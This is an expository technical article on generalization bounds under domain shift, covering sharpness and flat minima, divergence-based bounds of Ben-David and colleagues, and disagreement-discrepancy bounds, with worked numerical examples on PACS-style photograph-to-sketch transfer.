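# Sharpness-based bounds for out-of-distribution generalization

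## Domain shift, generalization bounds and flat minima

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is a machine-learning model's ability to keep its error low on data from a different distribution than its training data. Most statistical learning theory assumes an easier case, in which training and test data are drawn independently from a single distribution. That assumption often fails in practice. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe an image classifier that is trained on real photographs but has to recognize art paintings, and a recommender system that is trained on users in the United States but serves people in other countries.

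A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on a model's error. When the test data come from a different distribution than the training data, the classical bounds combine the training error, a distance between the two distributions, and the size of the class of models that training could have picked. More recent bounds also use the solution's sharpness, which is how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their learned values.

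### Source risk, target risk and the two gaps

The running example is PACS, a dataset of about 10,000 images of seven kinds of object, including dogs and horses, in four styles: photograph, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on the photographs and uses it on the sketches. The photographs come from the *source domain* and the sketches from the *target domain*. *Domain shift* is any difference between the two domains' distributions, whether in the inputs, the labels or the relation between them. In this example the shift is mostly in the inputs, since a sketched horse is still a horse but lacks the colour and most of the texture of a photographed one. Researchers who work with PACS usually train on three of the styles and test on the fourth, with no images from the fourth in training, a set-up called *domain generalization*.

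Write $\theta$ for the weights of the model, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\ell_\theta(z)$ for the loss on an example $z$, which consists of an image and its correct label. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is simply the error rate. In the notation of Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, the averages that matter are

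$$\mathcal{L}_S(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_S}[\ell_\theta(z)],\qquad \mathcal{L}_T(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_T}[\ell_\theta(z)],\qquad \widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_\theta(z_i).$$

The source risk $\mathcal{L}_S$ is the average loss over the source distribution $\mathcal{D}_S$, and the target risk $\mathcal{L}_T$ is the average loss over the target distribution $\mathcal{D}_T$. The empirical risk $\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S$ is the average loss over the $n$ photographs the engineer has. It is the only one of the three that anyone can compute exactly, and training that only minimizes it is called empirical risk minimization (ERM).

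Adding and subtracting the source risk splits the target risk into a known part and two gaps:

$$\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)=\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\theta)+\underbrace{\big[\mathcal{L}_S(\theta)-\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\theta)\big]}_{\text{sampling gap}}+\underbrace{\big[\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_S(\theta)\big]}_{\text{domain-shift gap}}.$$

Suppose the classifier gets 1% of its training photographs wrong, 5% of new photographs and 35% of sketches. The sampling gap is then 4 percentage points and the domain-shift gap is 30. The engineer can estimate the sampling gap by setting some photographs aside, and can shrink it by collecting more. Estimating the domain-shift gap requires labelled sketches, and collecting more photographs need not bring it close to zero. Any guarantee about the domain-shift gap therefore needs an assumption about how the target resembles the source. Yu and colleagues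 note that no model can generalize to test data that bear no resemblance to the training data.

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) point out in *SWAD* that ERM can reach several solutions with similar training loss but very different target risk. Even so, when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared domain generalization methods under one protocol, DomainBed, plain ERM matched or outperformed the purpose-built methods. These results raise the question of what separates good ERM solutions from bad ones with similar training loss.

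### What a bound guarantees, and when it is vacuous

The simplest generalization bound concerns only the sampling gap, for a single model that someone fixed before looking at the data. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent draws, gives

$$\mathcal{L}_S(\theta)\le\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\theta)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

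With 10,000 photographs and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is about 0.012. A classifier that gets 3% of the photographs wrong therefore has a source risk of at most 4.2%, unless the sample is among the 5% for which the bound can fail. This probability covers only the draw of the sample, not the choice of target domain, which most of this theory treats as given.

Training spoils the easy calculation, because the weights now depend on the same photographs that measure the error. The usual remedy is a bound that holds for every model in the class at once, at a price that grows with the size of the class. In a typical version, which Zou and colleagues use as their point of comparison, the price is of order $\sqrt{d'/n}$, where $d'$ is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of output the class can produce. For a ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 23 million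 weights, take $d'$ to be roughly the number of weights and the hidden constant to be 1. With 10,000 images the term is then $\sqrt{2300}$, or about 48. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the inequality is true and useless. A bound larger than the largest possible loss is *vacuous*. (The definition needs a largest possible loss, which is one reason why theorems in this field so often assume a bounded one.)

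Better constants would not fix a bound that depends only on training error and the model class, because large networks have enough weights to fit even random labels. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, extend an earlier experiment that illustrates the problem. They trained one network on 6,000 correctly labelled handwritten digits and others on the same digits plus extra images with wrong labels. All the networks fit the original 6,000 digits, but those trained with wrong labels did badly on new digits. Such a bound has the same value for all of these networks, so it must be high enough to cover the worst of them. Fan and colleagues also found that the region around the trained weights where training loss stayed below 0.1 was much smaller for the networks that generalized badly. A bound that took this region into account could in principle distinguish them from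 the network that generalized well.

It would not automatically be a useful bound, though, because a quantity can appear in a valid upper bound and still be a poor guide to actual error. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) give the example of the VC dimension, another classical measure of class size. A larger VC dimension typically goes with better generalization, although the bounds suggest the opposite.

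### Curvature and three measures of sharpness

Hold the training data fixed and the empirical risk becomes a function of the weights alone. With one weight its graph is a curve, with two it is a surface, and with 23 million it is what researchers call the loss landscape. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so what happens nearby depends on the second derivatives. The *Hessian* $H$ is the matrix that collects them, with entries $H_{ij}=\partial^2\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S/\partial\theta_i\partial\theta_j$. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights,

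$$\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\theta+\Delta)\approx\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta.$$

Each eigenvalue of $H$ is the curvature along one direction. In trained networks, a few of these eigenvalues are large and most are close to zero, according to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026).

One measure of sharpness is the worst rise in loss within a radius $\rho$ of the learned weights, $\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho}\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\theta+\Delta)-\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\theta)$. Another is the average rise over random perturbations of a given size, which Cha and colleagues estimate from 100 random samples at a chosen distance. A third is either the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ or the trace of the Hessian $H$. These measures are closely related when $\rho$ is small. At a minimum of the loss, the worst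 rise is about $\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$, and the average rise under Gaussian noise with variance $\rho^2$ in every weight is about $\tfrac12\rho^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$.

Worst-case and average-case sharpness can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose two models have 1,000 weights each, and model A has curvature 100 in one direction and none in the other 999, while model B has curvature 1 in all 1,000. Within a radius of 0.1, the largest rise in loss is 0.5 for A and 0.005 for B, so A looks a hundred times sharper. Averaged over all directions at that same distance, the rise is 0.0005 for A and 0.005 for B, so B looks ten times sharper. It is therefore worth checking which measure each author used before comparing two results on "flatness". Rescaling the weights can also change such measures arbitrarily without changing any predictions, which *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026)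 calls a critical limitation.

### Where the flat-minimum idea came from

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the idea of flat minima in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) and developed it in *Flat Minima* (1997). They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays small and the network computes nearly the same function throughout. They based their argument on the minimum description length principle, which holds that a model that takes fewer bits to write down should overfit less. If the error hardly changes when a weight moves by $\pm0.1$, one can store that weight coarsely. If the weight has to be right to within $\pm0.001$, storing it takes $\log_2 100$, or nearly 7, more bits. These differences add up over all the weights, so a flat minimum has a much shorter description than a sharp one. They also required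 the network to be about equally sensitive to the permitted error in each weight, since for a region of given volume this gives the shortest expected description.

Their algorithm searched for such regions directly. In one experiment, it learned to classify noisy points in the plane from 200 training examples, where noise made an error rate of 9.27% unavoidable. Over ten paired runs, ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that rate, and flat-minimum search ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. In another experiment, they trained on German stock-market indicators from 1966 to 1972 and tested on 1973 to 1990, and their method again beat the alternatives they tried. The test data came from a later period than the training data, which is something like a domain shift, although their argument was about overfitting.

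The idea became popular again with *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* by Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016). Networks learn in small steps, each based on a batch of training examples, and practitioners had noticed that very large batches gave worse models. Keskar and colleagues trained each of six networks five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches of a tenth of the training set. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case. They measured the largest percentage rise in loss within a tiny box around the final weights.

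| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
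| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

In every row of the table, the large-batch solution is sharper and less accurate. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the randomness of small batches pushes the weights out of narrow minima, so that training settles only in wide ones. Larger increases in sharpness don't always come with larger drops in accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rises about 167-fold and accuracy falls by 0.2 points, while for the shallow CIFAR-100 network, sharpness rises about 9-fold and accuracy falls by 3.1 points.

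The causal explanation is also open to doubt. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) repeats another of Keskar's observations, that small-batch training ends farther from the starting weights, and batch size could matter through that distance. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) cites experiments in which the accuracy gap arose because large-batch training made fewer weight updates, and disappeared once the researchers adjusted that number. These experiments rule out batch size itself as the cause, but they do not settle whether the networks trained with the adjusted number of updates generalize well because they are flatter.

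Nobody has shown that flat minima always generalize better, and Huang and Deng still call the idea a heuristic. Fan and colleagues report a clear counterexample. They measured the loss on a small part of a large digit dataset and found that networks trained on the whole dataset sat in narrower regions than networks trained on that part alone, yet generalized far better. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, find that standard regularization often produces minima that are sharper and generalize better. The heuristic has still led to useful methods, including sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains against the worst loss within a small radius of the current weights, and the use of averaged weights as the final model.

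### The sideways shift in one dimension

Description length is one reason to prefer a flat minimum. The reason that people usually give when they discuss domain shift is more geometric, and one weight is enough to show it. Let the source loss near a minimum at $w=0$ be $\tfrac12cw^2$, where $c$ is the curvature. Compare a flat minimum with $c=1$ and a sharp one with $c=100$. Both have a source loss of zero, so ERM gives no reason to prefer either. Now suppose the target loss is the same curve moved sideways by 0.1, so that it equals $\tfrac12c(w-0.1)^2$. The weight is still where training left it, at $w=0$, and the target loss there is

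$$\tfrac12\cdot1\cdot0.1^2=0.005\ \text{ at the flat minimum,}\qquad \tfrac12\cdot100\cdot0.1^2=0.5\ \text{ at the sharp one.}$$

The same shift costs a hundred times more at the sharp minimum. Doubling the shift would quadruple both figures.

The comparison depends on the two minima being equally deep and on both curves shifting by the same distance. If the flat minimum is 0.2 higher, its loss is still lower at a shift of 0.1 (0.205 against 0.5), but at a shift of 0.05 the sharp minimum has the lower loss (0.125 against about 0.201). If the minima are equally deep but the sharp curve shifts by only 0.01, its loss rises by 0.005, the same as the flat curve's at a shift of 0.1.

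Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, treat the case of many weights. If $s$ is the vector from the training minimum to a nearby test minimum, the test loss is about $\tfrac12s^{\top}Cs$ higher at the training minimum than at the test minimum, where $C$ is the Hessian of the test loss at the test minimum. Only the curvature along $s$ matters, but $s$ is unknown during training, so the cautious choice is to keep the curvature low in every direction. *ZENITH* (2026) assumes the worst direction and bounds the increase by $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\|s\|^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the training Hessian, used in place of the test Hessian.

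This argument assumes that a change in the data affects the loss like a move in weight space, which the definition of domain shift does not require. *ZENITH* explicitly makes this a modelling assumption, even for training and test sets from one distribution. There is decent evidence for the assumption in that case. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, plotted training loss and test error over the same plane of weights and found two similar surfaces, slightly offset. Bradley and colleagues trained two networks on the CIFAR-10 images, then continued training on the test images to locate the nearby test minimum. Their formula roughly matched the measured test loss, and its curvature term contributed more than the loss at the test minimum.

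The case for flatness is less certain under a real domain shift. Cha and colleagues conjecture that the source and target landscapes differ more than training and test landscapes usually do, which would make flatness more valuable. But a domain shift can do more than move the landscape sideways. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) plots the loss surface of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 images with increasing amounts of added noise. Heavy noise made the surface flatter and raised the loss overall, and flatness does not protect against that upward shift. If the target curves in the example also rose by 0.3 everywhere, the flat model's loss would be 0.305, of which 0.3 would be unrelated to curvature. A proof that low sharpness limits target risk therefore has to relate changes in the data to changes in the weights, and account separately for any effects that this relation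 does not capture.

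## Bounds based on the distance between domains

The classical way to bound the domain-shift gap is to compare the two distributions, without using weights or curvature. The comparison counts only differences that could matter to a model from the chosen class. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard version of the result for *domain adaptation*, where the engineer has labelled examples from the source domain and unlabelled ones from the target. In the PACS example, the engineer would have the sketches but not their labels.

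"A Theory of Learning from Different Domains" starts with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any set of inputs. Target risk exceeds source risk by at most twice this distance, plus a term for any difference in the labels. But finite samples from arbitrary distributions are not enough to estimate total variation accurately. It is also stricter than necessary because it fully counts differences that no model in the class responds to, such as fine pixel noise that may differ between photographs and sketches.

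### Deriving the bound

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of models, for instance one network with every possible setting of its weights. For two models $h$ and $h'$, let $\mathrm{dis}_S(h,h')$ be the probability that they give different answers on a random source input, and $\mathrm{dis}_T(h,h')$ the same probability for a target input. The *divergence* is twice the largest change in disagreement, between one domain and the other, that any pair of models in the class can show:

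$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big|\mathrm{dis}_S(h,h')-\mathrm{dis}_T(h,h')\big|.$$

The subscript denotes the symmetric difference, the set of inputs on which two binary classifiers disagree. The factor of 2 is a convention and cancels in the bound.

Now let $h^*$ be the model in the class with the lowest sum of source and target risk. That sum, $\mathcal{E}^*=\mathcal{L}_S(h^*)+\mathcal{L}_T(h^*)$, is the *joint error*, for which many papers write $\lambda$. Whenever a model $h$ gets an input wrong, either $h$ disagrees with $h^*$ on it or $h^*$ is wrong too. This is the triangle inequality for classification error, and the proof uses it once in each domain:

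$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_T(h)&\le \mathcal{L}_T(h^*)+\mathrm{dis}_T(h,h^*)\\
&\le \mathcal{L}_T(h^*)+\mathrm{dis}_S(h,h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)\\
&\le \mathcal{L}_T(h^*)+\mathcal{L}_S(h^*)+\mathcal{L}_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)\\
&=\mathcal{L}_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)+\mathcal{E}^*.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line replaces disagreement on the target with disagreement on the source. By the definition of the divergence, these two disagreements differ by at most half the divergence.

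Suppose the photograph classifier has a source risk of 5%, the best joint model gets 3% of photographs and 6% of sketches wrong, and the rate at which any two models disagree differs by at most 25 percentage points between the two styles. The target risk is then at most $0.05+0.25+0.09=0.39$. This bound would be reasonably tight for a classifier that gets 35% of sketches wrong, but 25 points is an optimistic figure for a large network.

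### Estimating the divergence from unlabelled data

Whether two models disagree on an image does not depend on the correct label, so the engineer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled photographs and sketches. Ben-David and colleagues turn the estimate into an ordinary classification problem. Mix the two samples, train a *domain classifier* to say which domain each input came from, and let $e_S$ and $e_T$ be its error rates on the source and target samples. If it is the best domain classifier in its class, half the empirical divergence is

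$$\tfrac12\hat d=1-(e_S+e_T).$$

A domain classifier that does no better than guessing gives 0, and a perfect one gives 1. (To get the divergence over pairs, the domain classifiers have to include every pattern of disagreement between two models. Using single models instead gives a smaller number.)

This makes the bound loose for photographs and sketches. Sketches have almost no colour, which makes them easy to distinguish from photographs, and if an image network can tell the two domains apart with only 1% error on each, half the divergence is at least 0.98. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, note that the bound is always vacuous when some pair of models separates the domains perfectly, even if the trained classifier does well on both.

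The estimated divergence is also too low, whereas a guarantee needs an upper bound. Finding the best domain classifier is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes, so in practice engineers use a good one. Its error is higher than the best classifier's, which lowers the estimate. In domain generalization, there is no target data, so nobody can estimate the divergence to the target before the model is in use.

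Ben-David and colleagues tried the approach on Amazon product reviews, which they classified as positive or negative using linear classifiers on counts of 1,600 frequent words and word pairs. Apparel was the target domain, and books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods were the sources. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above 1/2, the error rate of random guessing. The estimate was still a useful measure of which domains were close, because it correlated well with the loss from training in one domain and testing in another.

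### Why the joint error has to stay

If a source and a target have the same input distribution but opposite labels, the divergence between them is zero, yet a model that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target example. Without the joint error, the bound on that model's target risk would be zero. With it, the bound holds, because any model that is right about an input in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so its two risks add up to 1.

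Less extreme versions are common. Ben-David and colleagues mention a spam filter trained on one group of users and then used by someone new. If the new user counts newsletters as spam and the others did not, the filter will misclassify newsletters for the new user, however similar the emails are.

The joint error is the only term that cannot be estimated from unlabelled data. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate it would not need to adapt a source classifier. They reasonably treated it as negligible for the product reviews, because one classifier can probably predict sentiment well for all products. *Euclid's Gift* (2025), on spatial reasoning in vision-language models, drops the term on the more general argument that continued scaling should produce a model with almost no error in either domain.

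This argument is partly right. A network large enough to learn both photographs and sketches does have a small joint error, provided that the labels are consistent. But *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Learning* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a trade-off in which a richer class may have a smaller joint error and a larger divergence. Enlarging the class until the joint error is negligible therefore tends to push the divergence towards its maximum.

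The term can also grow during training. *Domain-adversarial* methods, which the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives from this bound, train a network's internal features to be useful for the task while hiding which domain an input came from. This lowers the divergence between the two domains' features. But the network can still give sketched dogs the features of photographed horses, and sketched horses the features of photographed dogs. The divergence would then be near zero, even though every sketch would get the wrong label. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) gives examples in which aligned inputs are not enough for a source-trained classifier to work on the target. Formal impossibility theorems show the same thing in general.

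A paper's version of the bound may omit the joint error. Zou and colleagues include it in their appendix but not in the main text, where a corollary limits the difference between target and source risk to half the divergence plus a sampling term. The example with opposite labels contradicts that corollary as stated. The corollary does hold if a single function in the class labels both domains correctly, since the joint error is then zero.

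### The finite-sample form

So far the bound contains the true source risk and the true divergence, but the engineer has only samples. Replacing each with its empirical value adds a correction that grows with the complexity of the model class. Ben-David and colleagues measured this complexity by the VC dimension, which applies to yes-or-no classifiers. *Adversarial Multiple Source Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to models with outputs between 0 and 1, using the pseudo-dimension $d'$. The extension reduces the problem to classification by checking, for each threshold $t$, whether two models' outputs differ by more than $t$. The average difference between the outputs is the probability of exceeding $t$, averaged over all $t$ from 0 to 1, so its change between domains is at most the largest change in that probability at any single threshold.

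Zhao and colleagues leave the constants unspecified. Zou and colleagues write them out for one source domain, with $n$ labelled source examples and $n$ unlabelled target examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $h$ in the class,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_T(h)\le{}&\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(\widehat{S},\widehat{T})+\mathcal{E}^*\\
&+\sqrt{\frac{2d'\ln(en/d')}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}+4\sqrt{\frac{2d'\ln(2n)+\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.
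\end{aligned}$$

The first two square roots pay for using the empirical source risk, and the last one pays for estimating the divergence. Put in a pseudo-dimension of 1,000, which is about that of a linear model with 1,000 inputs, 10,000 samples from each domain and 95% confidence. The last term is then

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2000\cdot\ln 20{,}000+\ln 80}{10{,}000}}\approx4\sqrt{1.98}\approx5.6.$$

This term alone makes the bound vacuous, and the first two square roots add another 0.8. Getting the last term below 1 takes about 440,000 samples from each domain, and getting to 0.1 takes about 60 million. The constant 4 could be 2, because the lemma behind it adds four times the square root to the whole divergence and the bound contains only half the divergence. With that change, the last term would still be 2.8.

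The product reviews show the same problem on real data. Ben-David and colleagues had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per domain and a VC dimension of 1,601. With these values, their version of the term is between 9 and 10. They left it out of their calculations, reasoning that the unlabelled sample was large, though they also say they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers.

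With several source domains, as in PACS, Zhao and colleagues take a weighted average of the source risks and divergences. For $k$ source domains with $m$ labelled examples each, the sampling terms shrink with $km$ instead of $m$, if there are also $km$ unlabelled target examples. Pooling three styles therefore reduces the sampling terms, but the divergence stays large if all three are far from the fourth.

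### Where training drops out

For a given class, given samples and a given $\delta$, everything on the right-hand side except the first term is a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_T(h)\le\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(h)+C\qquad\text{for every }h\in\mathcal{H}.$$

The divergence in $C$ is a supremum over all pairs of hypotheses in the class, so it does not depend on which of them training selects. The joint error is that of $h^*$, which may differ greatly from the trained model. The rest of $C$ depends only on $d'$, $n$ and $\delta$. An engineer who trains a network once with small batches and once with large ones, and reaches 1% training error both times, therefore gets the same bound for both. Switching to SAM or weight averaging does not change the bound either, unless it changes the training error.

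An example with a single number as input shows the drawback. Let source inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, and target inputs uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. In both domains the correct answer is "yes" above 1 and "no" below it. The class consists of all rules that answer "yes" above some threshold $t$. Every source example is a "no", so any threshold of 1 or more has zero source risk. But the rule with $t=1$ is right about every target input, while the rule with $t=1.5$ is wrong about half of them.

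Two such rules disagree exactly on the interval between their thresholds. The interval from 1 to 1.5 has probability 0 in the source and 0.5 in the target, and no interval has a larger difference, so half the divergence is 0.5. The joint error is zero, and both rules get a bound of 0.5. This is the exact target error of the bad rule, whose threshold is 1.5, but it is uninformative about the good rule. Any valid bound shared by both rules must be at least this large.

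Domain-adversarial methods are a partial exception. If the class contains only the network's last layers, the divergence between the learned features depends on how training shaped them. But the theorem requires features that do not depend on the samples in the bound. If the features were learned from those samples, the pseudo-dimension must also account for the layers that compute them, and the trained model is again one member of a very large class.

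Other families of bounds replace the size of the hypothesis class with a quantity that depends on the outcome of training. PAC-Bayes bounds use a distribution over weights. Information-theoretic bounds, such as those in *Algorithm-Dependent Bounds for Representation Learning of Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2023), use the mutual information between the data and the learned parameters.

### What the classical bounds are good for

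A bound that holds for every model in the class at once also holds however the model is chosen, including by training methods developed after 2010 or by setting the weights by hand. It does not require training to have reached a minimum of the loss, or the two distributions to have a particular shape. Bounds that involve sharpness have to be less general.

For transfer to work, the bound requires a small source risk, a small shift as measured by its effect on the predictions of models in the class, and little conflict between the source and target labellings. These requirements have been useful in practice even where the bound's numerical value was not. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to lower the source risk and the divergence together, using product reviews from three categories as sources and a fourth as the target. Accuracy was 78.6% on books and 80.7% on DVDs, compared with 76.6%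 and 75.9% for an ordinary network of the same basic design. The gains on electronics and kitchen goods were under one percentage point.

Ben-David and colleagues also used the theory to predict how best to combine source data with a few labelled target examples. Source data are plentiful but biased, and beyond some number of target examples, the bias raises the bound more than the extra data lower it. The bound is then lowest when the source data are ignored, however many there are. With a VC dimension of 1,601 and a total divergence of 0.715, this happens at about 3,130 target examples. In their experiments, the curves of actual error had much the same shape as the curves from an approximation to the bound, and the mix of source and target data that minimized the approximation also gave low error.

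### Other distances between domains

Later work replaced the divergence with other distances, some of which keep the supremum over the class. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) introduced the *discrepancy distance*, which still takes a supremum over all pairs of models but measures their disagreement with a general loss instead of a count of differing answers. The paper estimates this distance with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class can fit random noise on the actual sample. This complexity can be much smaller than the VC dimension suggests. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) proves the corresponding bound, including the joint error, for losses that satisfy the triangle inequality. Squared error does not satisfy it, because predictions of 0 and 2 are each at squared distance 1 from a prediction of 1 but at squared distance 4 from each other.

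An *integral probability metric* is the largest difference between a function's averages on two domains, over all functions in a chosen set. *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (2013) derives this set from the model class, so its bound still contains a supremum over the set. If the functions are the models' losses on labelled examples, the bound needs no separate joint error term, but estimating the metric requires labels from the target domain.

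The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is also an integral probability metric, whose set contains every function with a slope of at most 1, whether or not it comes from a model. The bound depends on the model through a Lipschitz constant $L$, the steepest slope of the model's loss as the input changes. If every target input is a source input moved by a distance $s$, with the same label, the risk rises by at most $Ls$. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) applies this to each class separately, for example comparing photographed horses with sketched horses, and adds a term for changes in how common each class is. Two solutions with equal training error can get different Wasserstein bounds if $L$ is computed for each trained network instead of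 once for the whole model class. The bounds then differ because the networks differ in their sensitivity to changes in the input, which is not the same as sharpness in the weights.

*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which depends only on the two distributions and not on a class of functions. Its bound also contains a constant that is small when the learned model is stable. The distance is at most $\sqrt{\ln 2}\approx0.83$, and it reaches this maximum whenever the two distributions do not overlap. Photographs and sketches barely overlap, so the distance between them is close to the maximum.

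| Distance | What the supremum runs over | How the learned model enters |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence of Ben-David and colleagues | All pairs of models in the class | It does not |
| Discrepancy distance | All pairs of models, with a general loss | It does not |
| Integral probability metric over the class | All functions from the class | It does not |
| Wasserstein distance | All functions with slope at most 1 | Through the slope of its loss in the input |
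| Jensen-Shannon distance | No model class | Through a separate stability constant |

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) narrows the supremum in the divergence to models whose error is at most $\tau$ in one of the two domains. This excludes models that no training run would return, but the divergence is still the same for all models that fit the source well.

### Divergences that depend on the learned model

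The proof of the classical bound uses the supremum for only one pair, the trained model $h$ and the unknown $h^*$. By the time anyone evaluates the bound, $h$ is known, and a search over the other model is enough:

$$\mathrm{disc}_h(S,T)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal{H}}\big(\mathrm{dis}_T(h,f)-\mathrm{dis}_S(h,f)\big).$$

This is never larger than half the divergence, and it can replace that term in the bound. *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) develops a version for classifiers with a margin loss, which also accounts for how confidently a classifier separates the classes. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) restates another version based on f-divergences, a family of distances, and its bound also includes a joint error.

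In the threshold example, the new term is 0.5 for the rules at 1 and 1.5. It is only 0.25 for the rule at 1.25, since any threshold that disagrees with that rule on more than a quarter of the target inputs also disagrees with it on the source. So the bound now differs between models with the same source risk, but it does not rank them correctly. The rule at 1.25 has the lowest bound even though it is wrong on a quarter of the target inputs and the rule at 1 is always right. Target labels would be needed to know this, and without them the bound is lowest for the rule with the smallest worst-case error over the possible labellings.

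Rosenfeld and Garg made the idea practical for deep networks. They start from the identity that target risk equals source risk plus the difference between the classifier's disagreement with the true labelling function on target data and on source data. Because that function is unknown, they train a *critic*, a second classifier that agrees with the trained one on source data and disagrees with it as much as possible on target data. They then assume that the critic's difference in disagreement is at least as large as the true labelling function's. With $n$ samples from each domain, their sampling term is $\sqrt{5\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. For 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, this is 0.027, compared with 5.6 in the classical bound. The term doesn't depend on the size of the classifier class because the inequality behind it only has to hold for one pair of classifiers. This requires measuring the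 critic on examples not used to train it.

The critics were linear classifiers on the network's learned features or outputs. Across image benchmarks that included DomainNet and CIFAR-10, the bound held in nearly every case and stayed below 1 even where accuracy fell by 70%. Methods that only estimate target accuracy were about right on average but often too optimistic, especially under large shifts. However, the guarantee depends on the assumption about the critic, which Rosenfeld and Garg note is equivalent to the bound itself, up to sampling terms. The assumption is in effect a well-tested conjecture about which labellings are plausible. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, add the joint error back for cases where source and target follow different labelling rules.

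Training the critic is a further problem because it requires a smooth substitute for the count of disagreements. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the substitutes in both of these works can fail to find the largest disagreement, even with unlimited data. When the critic misses it, the bound is too low and may understate the error on the new domain. The paper's replacement found a larger disagreement in almost 80% of the scenarios tested.

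Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the source risk from the bound, by changing what training aims for. The new target is a model $h$ whose disagreement with each $f$ in the class, on target inputs, is at most $f$'s own source risk plus a small $\epsilon$. Taking $f=h^*$ and applying the triangle inequality once gives

$$\mathcal{L}_T(h)\le\mathrm{dis}_T(h,h^*)+\mathcal{L}_T(h^*)\le\mathcal{L}_S(h^*)+\epsilon+\mathcal{L}_T(h^*)=\mathcal{E}^*+\epsilon.$$

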